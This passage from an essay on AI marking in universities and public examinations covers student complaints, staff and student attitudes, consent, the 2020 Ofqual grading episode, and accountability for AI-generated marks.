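He describes a case in which an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's own account more weight than the result from an AI-detection tool. A marker who had approved AI marks at 200 an hour could give a much less helpful account, and the software's log would record an average of 18 seconds per mark.

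Dickinson is probably right that such a complaint could get a hearing, but the loss to universities may be smaller than his headline suggests. The Act refers to matters of academic judgement, and an essay's worth remains one even if a machine proposed the mark. The OIA could find that no academic had judged the essay and ask the university to have one mark it, without choosing a mark itself. This extra marking would be a nuisance for one essay, but very expensive if it covered a whole year group.

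Hurried human marking raises the same doubt. Dickinson (2025) mentions academics who complained that their workload model gave them 15 minutes to read, grade and comment on a 2,000-word essay. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes more than eight minutes, which leaves less than seven for grading and comments. A university that wants to rely on academic judgement should make sure its staff have time to exercise it, with or without AI. If it uses AI, it is safest for the academic to record a mark before seeing the AI's.

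### What students and staff think

The psychology-essay project OPRAISE held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One thought that a student who had worked hard and got terrible feedback from AI might feel that the essay hadn't reached "anyone of importance". The staff and students valued human contact, and saw marking as part of what academics and students owe each other.

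They also tolerated, and sometimes welcomed, differences between human markers, but were less willing to accept variation in AI. The project's three models all chose the same degree band for only 56% of the essays, so a student who put a marked essay into a different chatbot could easily get a different band and feel aggrieved. Their reluctance is understandable, because academics who disagree can each defend a view and disagreement between programs may just look arbitrary, but a student who misses a First loses as much in either case.

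The groups' views on feedback were more mixed. When AI and human comments were the same length, participants struggled to tell them apart. After learning which was which, some preferred the longer, more detailed kind, while others thought it might put them off. These responses don't show that people think less of feedback once they know AI wrote it.

Some participants thought AI might solve the problem of subjectivity in human marking. Some also agreed that "a specialised marking tool" with high reliability would inspire more confidence than "AI marking". If a university responded by just changing the name, students who later found out what the tool was would have a new reason for distrust. Trust was already low. Staff suspected universities would use AI to cut jobs, and students weren't sure their courses were good value.

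A sample of twenty-five people, all from one discipline, can't show how common these opinions are. Other reports suggest that opposition is widespread. Times Higher Education described an "overwhelmingly negative" reaction when a lecturer raised AI marking with students on a digital futures course. Dickinson writes that students tend to be vehemently opposed when asked about it, but he gives the finding little weight because the questions don't specify the kind of marking or whether humans are involved in it. A board could learn more by describing two or three arrangements to its own candidates, with the error rates and waiting times for each, and asking which they would choose. Candidates who worry about examiners' prejudices might well choose AI marking.

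Some universities treat human marking as a commitment to students. Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers* says that the University of Leicester believes in an implicit contract under which "trained, human experts" assess students' work. The article calls such commitments laudable but hypocritical, given long disputes over academics' pay and conditions. Students who value an expert's attention have reason to care about markers' pay and conditions as well as the commitment to human marking.

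### Asking for consent

One way to respect students' objections to AI marking is to let them refuse it. Jisc's *The Value of Student Consent* (2026) reports that institutions in its marking pilot disagreed about whether consent was a valid legal basis for processing students' work with AI. Some asked for consent anyway for the sake of trust, by opt-in or opt-out. The extra administration was generally manageable. Students worried about fairness, and about AI replacing their teachers or shrinking the job market they hoped to enter. Explanations worked best when they came from the students' own teachers.

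Jisc leaves open whether this could continue once AI marking became routine. In a public examination, consent would mean little unless candidates could refuse without losing anything, so the board would have to keep enough examiners for everyone who refused. The choice could also affect grades. If the AI pulled marks towards the middle, strong candidates would do better with an examiner and weak ones with the AI, and well-advised candidates would know this.

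### The grades of 2020

Trust in grades can collapse quickly, as it did in England in 2020. When the pandemic closed schools, Ofqual standardised the grades teachers had proposed, using a statistical model based on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. The model lowered nearly 40% of the proposed A-level grades. After protests, the government withdrew the calculated grades within days and let pupils have their teachers' grades where those were higher.

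The 2020 model assigned grades without examination scripts, so it was not AI marking. The lack of scripts was also a large part of the grievance, since an able pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a grade without sitting an examination. AI marking is at least based on the candidate's own work, which a person can reread if the candidate objects. But the public may not draw this distinction if an AI marker fails, and a board that cited average accuracy in its defence would sound much like the defenders of the 2020 model.

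### A name on the mark

A board could try to reassure candidates by having a named examiner sign every AI mark. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scripts, an examiner who signs 200 an hour receives about four wrong marks an hour, and may have no time to find any of them. Someone else chose the model and set the pace and the fee per script. If a candidate loses a university place because of a wrong mark, the examiner who signed it can be blamed for a mistake they could hardly have prevented.

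An examiner's signature means more when the examiner has read the work, can change the mark without penalty and can stop the marking if something seems wrong. An examiner who works under those conditions can fairly answer for missing the last page of an essay, but not for a fault in the model that affects thousands of scripts, because the fault may not be visible in one person's batch.

Colonna observes that the law increasingly spreads responsibility for oversight among those who build and use a system. This is realistic, but it can let everyone blame someone else. A board could avoid that by deciding in advance who answers for what. The supplier would answer for the accuracy of its test results and for telling the board about any change to the model. A senior executive at the board would answer for choosing the AI and for the time examiners get, and would have the power to suspend the AI.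 The board would still answer to the candidate, and would have to correct a wrong mark without first working out whose fault it was.
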